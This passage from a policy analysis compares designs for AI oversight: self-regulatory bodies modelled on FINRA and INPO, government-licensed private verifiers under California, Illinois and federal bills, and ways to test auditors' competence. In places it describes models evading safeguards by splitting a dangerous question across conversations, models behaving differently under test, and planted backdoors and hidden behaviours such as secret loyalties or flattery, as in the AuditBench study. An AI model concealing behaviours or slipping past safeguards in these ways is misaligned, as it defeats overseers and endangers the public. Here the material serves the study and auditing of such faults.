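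This requirement weakens Thomas's main argument for a private body, which is that the president could not dismiss its board. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of the agency that approves the board's rules and budget. A president who opposed a safety rule could therefore have the agency reject it without dismissing anyone on the board. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency may edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes. These terms would make interference slower and more public. The SRO's scientists would keep their jobs and could still publish their findings if the statute let them, so they would be better protected than CAISI's staff.

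### FINRA's record on misconduct

In 2022 FINRA gained the power to label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that at least 13 firms deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory events and brokers who had come from expelled firms. FINRA applied it to none of them in the first year, Kahn reports. SLCG's clients benefit from evidence against brokers, and FINRA may have had private information in some firms' favour. Still, SLCG used the kind of evidence the label was meant to reflect, and a few borderline cases would not easily explain why FINRA labelled none of the firms.

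A larger study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), used FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. FINRA's system exposed these advisers but left many of them in the industry. The study cannot show what share of all misconduct FINRA catches, because there are no records of undetected cases.

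Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, says its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A firm that cares only about money will break a rule if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is less than the cost of complying. If compliance costs $10 million and examiners catch one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter the firm. A safety measure that delays a frontier model could cost far more than that, so an AI SRO would need the power to hold up a release as well as impose fines.

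None of this proves that a government agency would have done better than FINRA. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite detailed warnings. But brokers' customers complain when they lose money, which gives examiners leads to investigate, whereas people harmed by a model's hidden flaw may not know about it until disaster strikes. Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

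### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear power offers better evidence for self-policing. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every commercial reactor operator joined. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and can recognise bad habits that a paperwork check would miss. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so a manager whose plant did badly has to face his peers.

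The companies accepted this scrutiny because one firm's accident could ruin them all, a shared risk reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another meltdown could have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of an accident. If the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened, each of the other operators can owe more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

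American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these improvements, but public regulation also became stricter and better operators bought many of the plants, so the figures don't show how much was due to INPO.

INPO also had the backing of a strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and senior executives left. Peer pressure helped to change the company, but only after a public body had shut the plant. Both organisations missed corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio,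 which had eaten through most of the thickness of a reactor lid by the time workers found it in 2002.

### Whether AI developers share those conditions

AI developers are only partly exposed to the consequences of each other's accidents. A catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, and their chief executives' warnings in September suggest they know this. A smaller accident might help the other companies. When the government forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, Anthropic's customers could switch to a competitor. Most electric utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could not take customers from a neighbour that had an accident.

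Competition also makes it harder for AI developers to share information than it was for nuclear operators, who lost little by teaching another company how to avoid a stuck valve. A developer that explained how its training had produced a deceptive model might reveal how to build a better one. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI have fought to keep trade secrets out of evaluators' reports. The United States also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to act when peer pressure on AI developers fails, and examiners do not yet have decades of operating experience on which to base standards of good practice.

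The developers do have one of INPO's advantages. There are only a few of them, so their leaders could meet in one room and compare grades, and each would be embarrassed to come last. A legislature could create another advantage by making every frontier developer contribute to the damages when one company's model causes a catastrophe. Each would then have a financial reason to insist that the others be careful, even if a rival's accident would also bring it new customers. Without that liability and a regulator able to halt a model, INPO's success is weak evidence that AI companies would police each other well.

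### Five questions for the designers

In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raised five questions that a FINRA-style body would have to answer (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. Thomas's design answers some of their questions better than others.

| Question | The difficulty | Nguyen and colleagues' remedy | Thomas's answer |
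|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies pay the body that judges them, and public board members can drift towards industry | Keep industry money out of writing the standards | Independent majority on the board and a levy on computing |
| National security | Test results may be military secrets, and spies will want them | A small cleared group advises on tests; separate public, company and classified reports | A supervisor with cleared staff; no foreign members |
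| Legitimacy | Allies may distrust an American industry body, and the public may find its concerns ignored | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups; protected money for work on rights such as privacy | Civil society may help to choose the first board; countries eventually accept each other's tests |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what testers see and employ most of the experts | Tie years of funding to access, including to internal models; build a career in evaluation | Compulsory tests, $1 million pay, and licences for safety officers inside companies |
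| Measurement | Tests go out of date, and a model can change after it passes | Certify processes and monitoring; admit that early results are provisional | Audits from training to use after release, and a threshold that changes |

They differ most over how many jobs to give one organisation. Thomas's SRO would write the rules, design the tests and check compliance. Nguyen and colleagues would give these jobs to separate organisations with separate funding. Only funders outside the industry could pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that produces AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, for example by pairing RAND's experience of classified research with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

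Under this division, a developer could improve the testing equipment without influencing the pass mark. But more organisations would have to coordinate when a model was due for release in 30 days, and the standard-writers would need neutral funding. Congress could supply it, but they would then depend on the annual funding votes that SROs are meant to avoid. A fixed share of Thomas's levy might be a fair compromise. The money would still come partly from AI companies, but they could not reduce it or choose who received it.

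Thomas's proposal is weakest on measurement. His SRO would have to pass or fail each model, and Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the science can support those judgments yet. An SRO could start by examining a developer's monitoring and incident records, which are easier to check, and block a release only when a test finds a clear danger. It should not treat a pass as proof that a model is safe.

### Where the American plan stands

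In September the companies began building an industry body without waiting for the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

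*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to create the authority without it, and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This body could write useful tests, but it would lack most of what makes FINRA an SRO. Companies could refuse to join, no agency would approve its rules, and a rival like Cohere would have no public supervisor to appeal to. Without an antitrust exemption, the members would also take a legal risk by agreeing to slow down together.

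The administration has not committed to a supervised version. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up an SRO. The force has 120 days from 4 October to send the president its recommendations, according to MeriTalk, so they are due by 1 February 2027. The White House statement on its 3 December meeting with the companies, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, did not mention an SRO.

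Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding, and the Democrats who won both chambers in November may prefer a public body. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the government's standards institute to write the safety standards and wants both officials and independent experts to test models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency that would also handle competition and data protection.

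The president could start without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government special powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust suits. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. Developers that wanted government contracts would have a reason to join, but the group could not stop a developer willing to give up those contracts.

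## Private verifiers licensed by government

A self-regulatory organisation makes one body responsible for a whole industry. A government could instead license several private assessors, let them compete for clients, and require each developer to hire one. California law and the FRONTIER Act both provide for such assessors, which they call independent verification organisations (IVOs), or verifiers.

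### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark, who first circulated the idea in 2019, call this arrangement a regulatory market. It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a low risk that a model will help terrorists.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch.
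4. The government checks the results, and suspends, restricts or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Besides writing reports, these regulators could fine their clients or impose requirements on them if the government authorised it. They might also build software that monitors a client's systems continuously.

In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, one of several they give, the government would set a date by which every developer of frontier models must hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for dangerous answers. A group of experts would license only companies whose work gave "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use a model to get better at making certain toxins. At first the experts would judge case by case what counts as high confidence. Later they could add specific measurements as they learned which tests worked.

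Hadfield and Clark expect competition to improve verification methods. The licence sets the required level of safety, so verifiers compete on cost and efficiency. Suppose one verifier has twenty specialists spend six weeks trying to break a model's safeguards, and a rival builds software that finds the same weaknesses in three days. Developers will prefer the rival, and the first verifier must invest in better methods or lose its clients. Hadfield and Clark think government engineers lack both the incentive and the financial backing to invent such tools. A market could attract venture capital and engineers who know the developers' systems because they built them.

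A verifier could also hold licences in several countries. A developer might then satisfy several governments by hiring one verifier, while each government kept its own limits. The United States and China, for example, would not have to agree on a common standard first.

Licensing private verifiers works only if the licence guarantees the quality of their work. If the government cannot tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, a verifier can cut its costs by checking less, and its clients will notice only that it is quick and cheap.

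### California's voluntary system

California's governor signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that developers are not required to hire a verifier. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose IVO status. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

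AB 1405 covers the wider group of AI auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, planned it as a registry of these auditors, according to *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The committee's analysis suggests a reason for making the system voluntary. Legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits but enacted none. They dropped audit requirements from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, and from a law on companion chatbots. Industry groups objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for the auditors' own conduct. SB 813 begins to address that objection by establishing who is qualified to audit. A later law could then require developers to use these verifiers. Until one does, verifiers will depend on developers volunteering, which those with the most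 to hide are the least likely to do.

Early drafts gave developers a much stronger reason to take part than the final law does, as the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the first version about AI, certification by a state-approved private body was an affirmative defence, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified at the time. The next version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could overcome with evidence. Later drafts had neither protection. In July the committee added a clause making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and the final law keeps it.

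Suppose a warehouse robot running on a certified model injures a worker. Under the first version, the certificate could have defeated her claim. Under the second, she would have had to overcome the presumption that the developer had been careful. Under the law as signed, the court considers the audit along with the other evidence. If a certificate could defeat a lawsuit, developers would have paid well for the easiest one to obtain. Developers now have less to gain from an audit, but a careless verifier can also do less damage.

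### Four texts compared

Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May, requires audits. The Illinois entries below are based on the California committee's summary of the bill.

| | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | AI auditors and verifiers | Developers of large models with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
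| **Is assessment compulsory?** | No | Yes, every year | Yes, with a report at least every six months |
| **What the assessor judges** | Risks of AI systems, and controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the developer follows the law | Whether the developer's safeguards are good enough |
| **How assessors qualify** | A state agency designates verifiers; AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors | They must follow generally accepted auditing standards | The Commerce Department licenses them after approving their plans |
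| **Who pays** | The assessed company may pay, but not according to the result | The developer hires the auditor | The developer hires the verifier; the bill does not specify who pays |
| **Who sees the report** | No duty to publish audits; the state receives yearly reports on methods | The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see it; the public gets a summary | The department and the developer receive it together; the public gets a redacted copy |
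| **How a licence is lost** | The agency may suspend or end a designation, for example over conflicts of interest | The summary mentions no licence | The department must revoke it on any of six findings |

Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act has a similar yearly audit for a wider group of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. These auditors need relevant experience but no licence. Only the largest developers also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance and judging adequacy to marking an essay. A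 professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer.

King supports the federal bill but finds gaps in whom it covers. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the verifier because it had no revenue, so he would apply the rule to any developer that crossed either threshold. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

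The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations", including audits, on developers in matters of catastrophic risk. SB 813 would probably survive because it requires nothing of developers. The Illinois audit requirement is less secure, and a court might have to decide whether an obligation that existed when Congress acted counts as new.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act will lapse

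Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, and one of its sponsors was still rewriting it at the end of November. King reports that the bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a member of the new Congress will have to reintroduce it. The July text is still the most detailed American plan for licensing verifiers, but a new version may differ from it.

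### One applicant under the FRONTIER Act

Under the U.S. House bill, a new firm founded by virologists and former AI company engineers, for example, would seek a licence from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules.

The firm first submits a plan that sets out the tests and methods it will use, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, how it will keep its methods up to date, which subcontractors it will hire, and its staff's qualifications. The assessment has to cover cyberattacks and loss of control as well as biological weapons, so the virologists may need to hire a security company. The bill allows this but keeps the firm responsible for the whole assessment.

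To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the firm is independent of the AI industry. The engineers would presumably have to sell any shares in their former employers, although the bill leaves the details to the licensing rules. The Under Secretary must also find that every part of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the firm assesses reach an acceptable level of safety. That is a lot to conclude about a firm that may never have assessed a model. A verifier also has less control than this standard implies, because it can recommend changes but cannot order them. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks can advise on granting and revoking licences, but the Under Secretary decides.

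Developers already above the threshold must hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one with room for a client. If the rules take the full 180 days and the first licence follows immediately, these developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. If the Under Secretary licensed nobody, they would not have to hire a verifier.

A developer must give its verifier the unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems that the work reasonably requires, including for models used only internally. The developer may impose narrow security rules, and the verifier's report must describe any important limits on access. These rights are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its invited assessors. A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day. Over a year, that would be less than 1% of a company's revenue if it took in $40 billion,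 but the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

Suppose the firm discovers that a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, but gives the answer if the user spreads the question over several conversations. The firm recommends software that would examine each user's conversations together. The bill then sets this timetable:

1. The firm sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot ask for a milder version first. The firm's lead partner certifies that the report omits nothing material.
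2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the firm what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven days of that reply, the firm gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the firm's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the firm later learns something that invalidates an earlier finding, it must send a supplementary report within seven days.

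Suppose the developer replies that it will add the software next year, and the firm judges this inadequate. Once the developer has passed on that opinion and published the report, it has met the requirements of section 5 of the bill. That section sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, provide access, respond or publish, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. A developer can also be fined for material misrepresentations to the Under Secretary, so promising a repair it did not intend to make would be risky. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear from the bill whether these would bind developers or only verifiers.

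The government's only other way to force a repair is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. If the firm thinks the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines imminent as "present or impending", so a Secretary might treat an open hole in a safeguard against biological weapons as a present risk, or might wait for evidence that somebody was trying to use it. A clearer bill would let the Under Secretary order the repair of a serious weakness before it became an emergency.

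### When a verifier loses its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding that a verifier's plan was misleading, that the verifier seriously departed from the plan, that it lost its independence, that its methods are obsolete, or that it broke its duties under section 5. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, and the Under Secretary does not have to show that the verifier was careless. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

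The verifier can keep its licence by proving that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure resulted from the developer's refusal to make them, not from any deficiency in the verifier's work.

In the example, the firm warned about questions spread over several conversations, and the developer delayed the repair. If the Under Secretary later found the model unacceptably dangerous for that reason alone, the firm would keep its licence. The firm would lose its licence if the developer had installed the recommended software and it had not worked. It would probably also lose its licence if the model had a second serious weakness that the firm had missed, because the failure would be partly its own.

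This exception is fair to a verifier that gives good advice to a stubborn client. Without it, verifiers would avoid the most reckless developers, who most need assessing. But the exception also encourages verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every correction they can think of. A developer that received 200 recommendations could not easily tell which five mattered. The licensing rules could discourage this by requiring verifiers to rank their recommendations and explain what would happen if the developer ignored each one.

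The Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's license based on test results, before anyone is hurt. The bill would also allow a verifier to keep its license after a disaster, since a model whose expected benefits outweighed its risks could still cause one, just as a sound aircraft can crash. In practice, an official would find it hard to defend the verifier in that situation.

Revocation may be too severe a penalty for the Under Secretary to use often. If only three firms held licences, revoking one could leave some developers without a verifier and the other two firms short of staff. The Under Secretary might then avoid any finding that required it. California's law lets its agency suspend a verifier, and Hadfield and Clark would allow a government to attach conditions to a licence. These milder penalties are easier to impose for a first mistake.

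The licence matters more because the FRONTIER Act removes most other penalties. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier for losses from a catastrophe, except over a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for verifiers. There is a good reason for the immunity, since few firms would apply for licences if a single disaster could produce claims far larger than a small firm could pay. But Hadfield and Clark cite as a warning the credit rating agencies that judged risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The law protected those agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no government body formally supervised them. The bill would give verifiers similar protection and rely on the Under Secretary to supervise them.

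### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers and presumably pay them. A developer in a hurry to release a model has reason to prefer a verifier that finds few problems. If six very large developers were split evenly among three verifiers, a verifier that lost one client to a more lenient competitor could lose half its income.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat. They also doubt that an industry with only two or three companies could support a competitive market of regulators. They would address weak competition partly by making it easy to switch regulators, but this also makes it easier to leave a strict one. Section 5 does not stop a developer from replacing its verifier after a harsh report, although the Under Secretary would already have the report. A statute could require a developer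 to keep its verifier for a fixed term, or to explain publicly why it had changed.

In many industries, people soon notice bad inspections. If an inspector passes dirty restaurants, diners get sick. But a verifier of frontier models could be lenient for years without causing a disaster. Suppose each model that a strict verifier passes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each model that a lenient verifier passes has a 1-in-100 chance. If each verifier oversees four models for five years, the strict one has a 98% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the lenient one has an 82% chance. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a verifier is lenient only from 50% to about 45%.

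King replies that verifiers will need to protect their reputations and licences, because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and the Commerce Department can remove the licence of one that does biased or careless work. Developers have some reason to want good verifiers, since they would suffer if a missed weakness led to an attack. But King also expects them to avoid verifiers that charge more, and a lenient verifier can be quick and cheap. The people who benefit most from strict verification, such as those an epidemic might kill, do not choose the verifier. King's argument about licences is more persuasive, but the threat of losing one works only if officials can recognise bad work before it leads to a disaster.

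Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, points instead to the federal bill's single public standard, under which a verifier that attracted clients by accepting more danger would be breaking the rules. But the standard is so loose that a lenient verifier could defend its decision by valuing the model's benefits more highly.

Hadfield and Clark add that competing regulators have an incentive to expose one another's cheating. But verifiers would see little of each other's work under the FRONTIER Act, because developers could redact the published reports to protect trade secrets and safety measures. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the state of the market and the verifiers' independence. Those reports might reveal general problems but not a particular bad assessment.

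Hadfield and Clark's best answer is for the government to test the regulators' work directly. In their example of drones that recognise faces, officials would try to break into systems that a private regulator oversees. Officials could likewise attack an AI model that a verifier had passed, looking for weaknesses the verifier should have found. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but does not require such reassessments. A legislature could also have someone other than the developer choose and pay the verifier, an arrangement that researchers have tested on auditors in other industries.

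### The government's own expertise

Private verification could also weaken the government's ability to supervise it. Verifiers would recruit from the same small group of specialists as public testing institutes, and could probably pay them more. Legislators might cut the institutes' budgets because they believed private firms had taken over the work. After a few years, officials might have to rely on verifiers to judge the quality of the verifiers' own methods.

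Hadfield and Clark accept that a government would still need its own technical experts and a reliable budget for supervision. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. Before the crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that supervision was inadequate. Independent verifiers would be better than a company certifying itself, but they would not help much if nobody in government could check them.

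Hadfield and Clark suggest that a regulatory market could make the government's job easier. Instead of supervising 1,000 companies that build AI systems in some field, officials might supervise five or ten private regulators and learn from all of them. This would greatly reduce the work of overseeing software that screens job applicants, which many companies make. It would help less with frontier models, which only a few developers build, because a government might need almost as many people to supervise the private regulators as to examine the developers directly.

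King would keep a strong public institute alongside the private market. He wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the government's testing centre, so that it can supply methods that officials and verifiers both trust. Other officials would handle licensing and enforcement. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre through fiscal year 2029, ten times its present budget. The Act does not include that money, and the fee it charges developers covers only the cost of registering them.

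The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge every applicant's methods, organise the expert panels and check the verifiers' work without guaranteed funding. Early drafts of SB 813 would have charged verifiers fees to pay for their supervision, and Congress could do the same, although fees from three or four small firms would not raise much. A charge on the largest developers would be more reliable.

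The government would need more than money to keep the knowledge in-house. The bill lets the Under Secretary see a verifier's unredacted reports and supporting materials on request, but it exempts these documents from freedom of information requests, so outside scientists could not check them. Congress could require government specialists to take part in some assessments and learn the methods by using them. It could also require each verifier to deposit its tests with CAISI, so the government would still have them if the firm closed or lost its licence.

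## Testing a candidate's technical competence

A statute or licence can authorise a body to judge AI models without making its staff good at finding faults. A principal that cannot do the work itself needs another way to find out whether a candidate can. One procedure is to define the task, check the candidate's people and equipment, review its methods, set tests with known answers, and grant limited authority before full authority. Accreditors already put laboratories through similar steps.

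### How accreditors judge laboratories

A water company that pays a laboratory to measure lead cannot tell from the report whether the figure is right. It can, however, check whether the laboratory is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Before granting accreditation, the accreditor sends assessors to interview the laboratory's staff, inspect its instruments and watch people carry out tests. Accreditation covers only the measurements it lists, so a laboratory accredited only for lead in water cannot claim accreditation for pesticides in fruit.

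According to a draft policy from UKAS (2026), the British accreditor, the standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. The usual comparison is a proficiency test, in which a provider sends the same sample to many laboratories and scores their results. A common score is *z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*, where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread that the provider allows. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure. If the accepted value for a water sample is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and *σ* is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong.

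Accreditors use these scores to assess laboratories, according to their international association, ILAC (2024). In Australia, NATA's *Proficiency Testing* (2021) requires laboratories applying for accreditation to take suitable tests too, and to check their results in some other way if none exists.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new body to accredit and fund evaluators. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define what counts as an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI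 from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Much of the laboratory system would carry over to AI. A government could license assessors for specific kinds of work after a separate organisation has tested them. Kalkar and colleagues would require that organisation to meet ISO/IEC 17043, the existing standard for providers of proficiency tests. But unlike the amount of lead in a water sample, a model's behaviour may change because it is being tested. A provider can also compare results from hundreds of water laboratories to identify outliers. Few bodies test frontier models, and they may all miss the same fault, so the provider has to know the right answer beforehand.

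### Defining the task

"Assess the risks of frontier AI" is too vague a task for an examination. A better task specifies the fault to look for, the system and the access allowed. For example, a candidate might get six weeks and full use of a model to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose approving assessors for particular categories of work, so a body qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess hacking abilities.

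A narrow task is easier to examine, but it can lead the body to answer the wrong question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. An auditor might clear the main product while a more dangerous internal model runs with fewer safeguards, or the company might loosen a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions.

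Their paper, published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical work | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
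| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months of work on one or more systems, with internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
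| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous checks by several teams, with surprise inspections and tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think the two highest levels were feasible yet. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain from a rule requiring them.

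A principal should choose the level before the body, because a team that is good at attacking one model may have nobody who can interpret training records. But the levels mainly describe access, time and method, so a team could spend a year inside a company, meet every condition of AAL-2, and still miss a fault that a better team would find in a week.

### Checking people and equipment

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, as well as specialists in particular dangers. Because few organisations employ all these experts, Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors while remaining responsible for the whole report.

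A selection panel can quickly exclude some unsuitable candidates by checking degrees, certificates and previous jobs. But a team with good credentials may still be poor at finding faults, and the experts named in an application may do little of the work once the body has its licence. The panel should ask who will carry out the assessments, then test them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a professional certificate that evaluators would renew periodically, and cite a privacy qualification that holders renew every two years. In AI, a two-year-old certificate would be weak evidence that someone can test the latest models.

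Equipment includes computing power, secure rooms and software for running and scoring tests. The panel needs to know whether the candidate controls these or borrows them, and whether it has ever done a whole evaluation itself. A candidate may have taken part in joint tests without doing so. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of government institutes, the closest AI testing has come to a comparison between laboratories. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Either body may be able to do a whole evaluation, but the exercises don't show whether it can.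 A panel can find out by having each candidate design, run and repeat one complete test alone.

### Reviewing the methods

Skilled people can apply a bad method consistently. For decades, some forensic dentists matched bite marks to suspects' teeth, and American courts accepted their evidence. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that the method had no adequate scientific foundation. Testing whether dentists followed the procedure correctly would not have revealed this.

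Kalkar and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, and would require evidence of what a method can measure and under what conditions. They point to nuclear power, where regulators judge computer models of reactor accidents partly by comparing their predictions with experiments. An AI assessor can sometimes make a similar comparison. If it uses a written quiz to judge whether an AI model would help an amateur in a laboratory, it can give some volunteers the model, set them a harmless laboratory task, and see whether the quiz predicted how much the model helped. But it cannot safely test a forecast that a model would help someone start an epidemic.

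If everyone on the panel learned the same methods, they may mistake common practice for proof when they review a candidate's methods. Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the questions that assessors can already answer reliably from those they cannot, and requiring assessors to disclose when no reliable method exists. To test whether candidates would disclose this, a panel could ask them a question that nobody can yet answer.

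### Planting faults

The most direct test of competence is to hide faults in some models and see whether the candidate finds them. An examiner might train one model to drop its safeguards when a user writes in an obscure language, and another to favour a particular government. The candidate receives these models mixed with clean ones and has to say which are faulty and how.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a public set of this kind, built mainly at Anthropic and its research fellowship. It contains 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts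 using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger investigator might do better.

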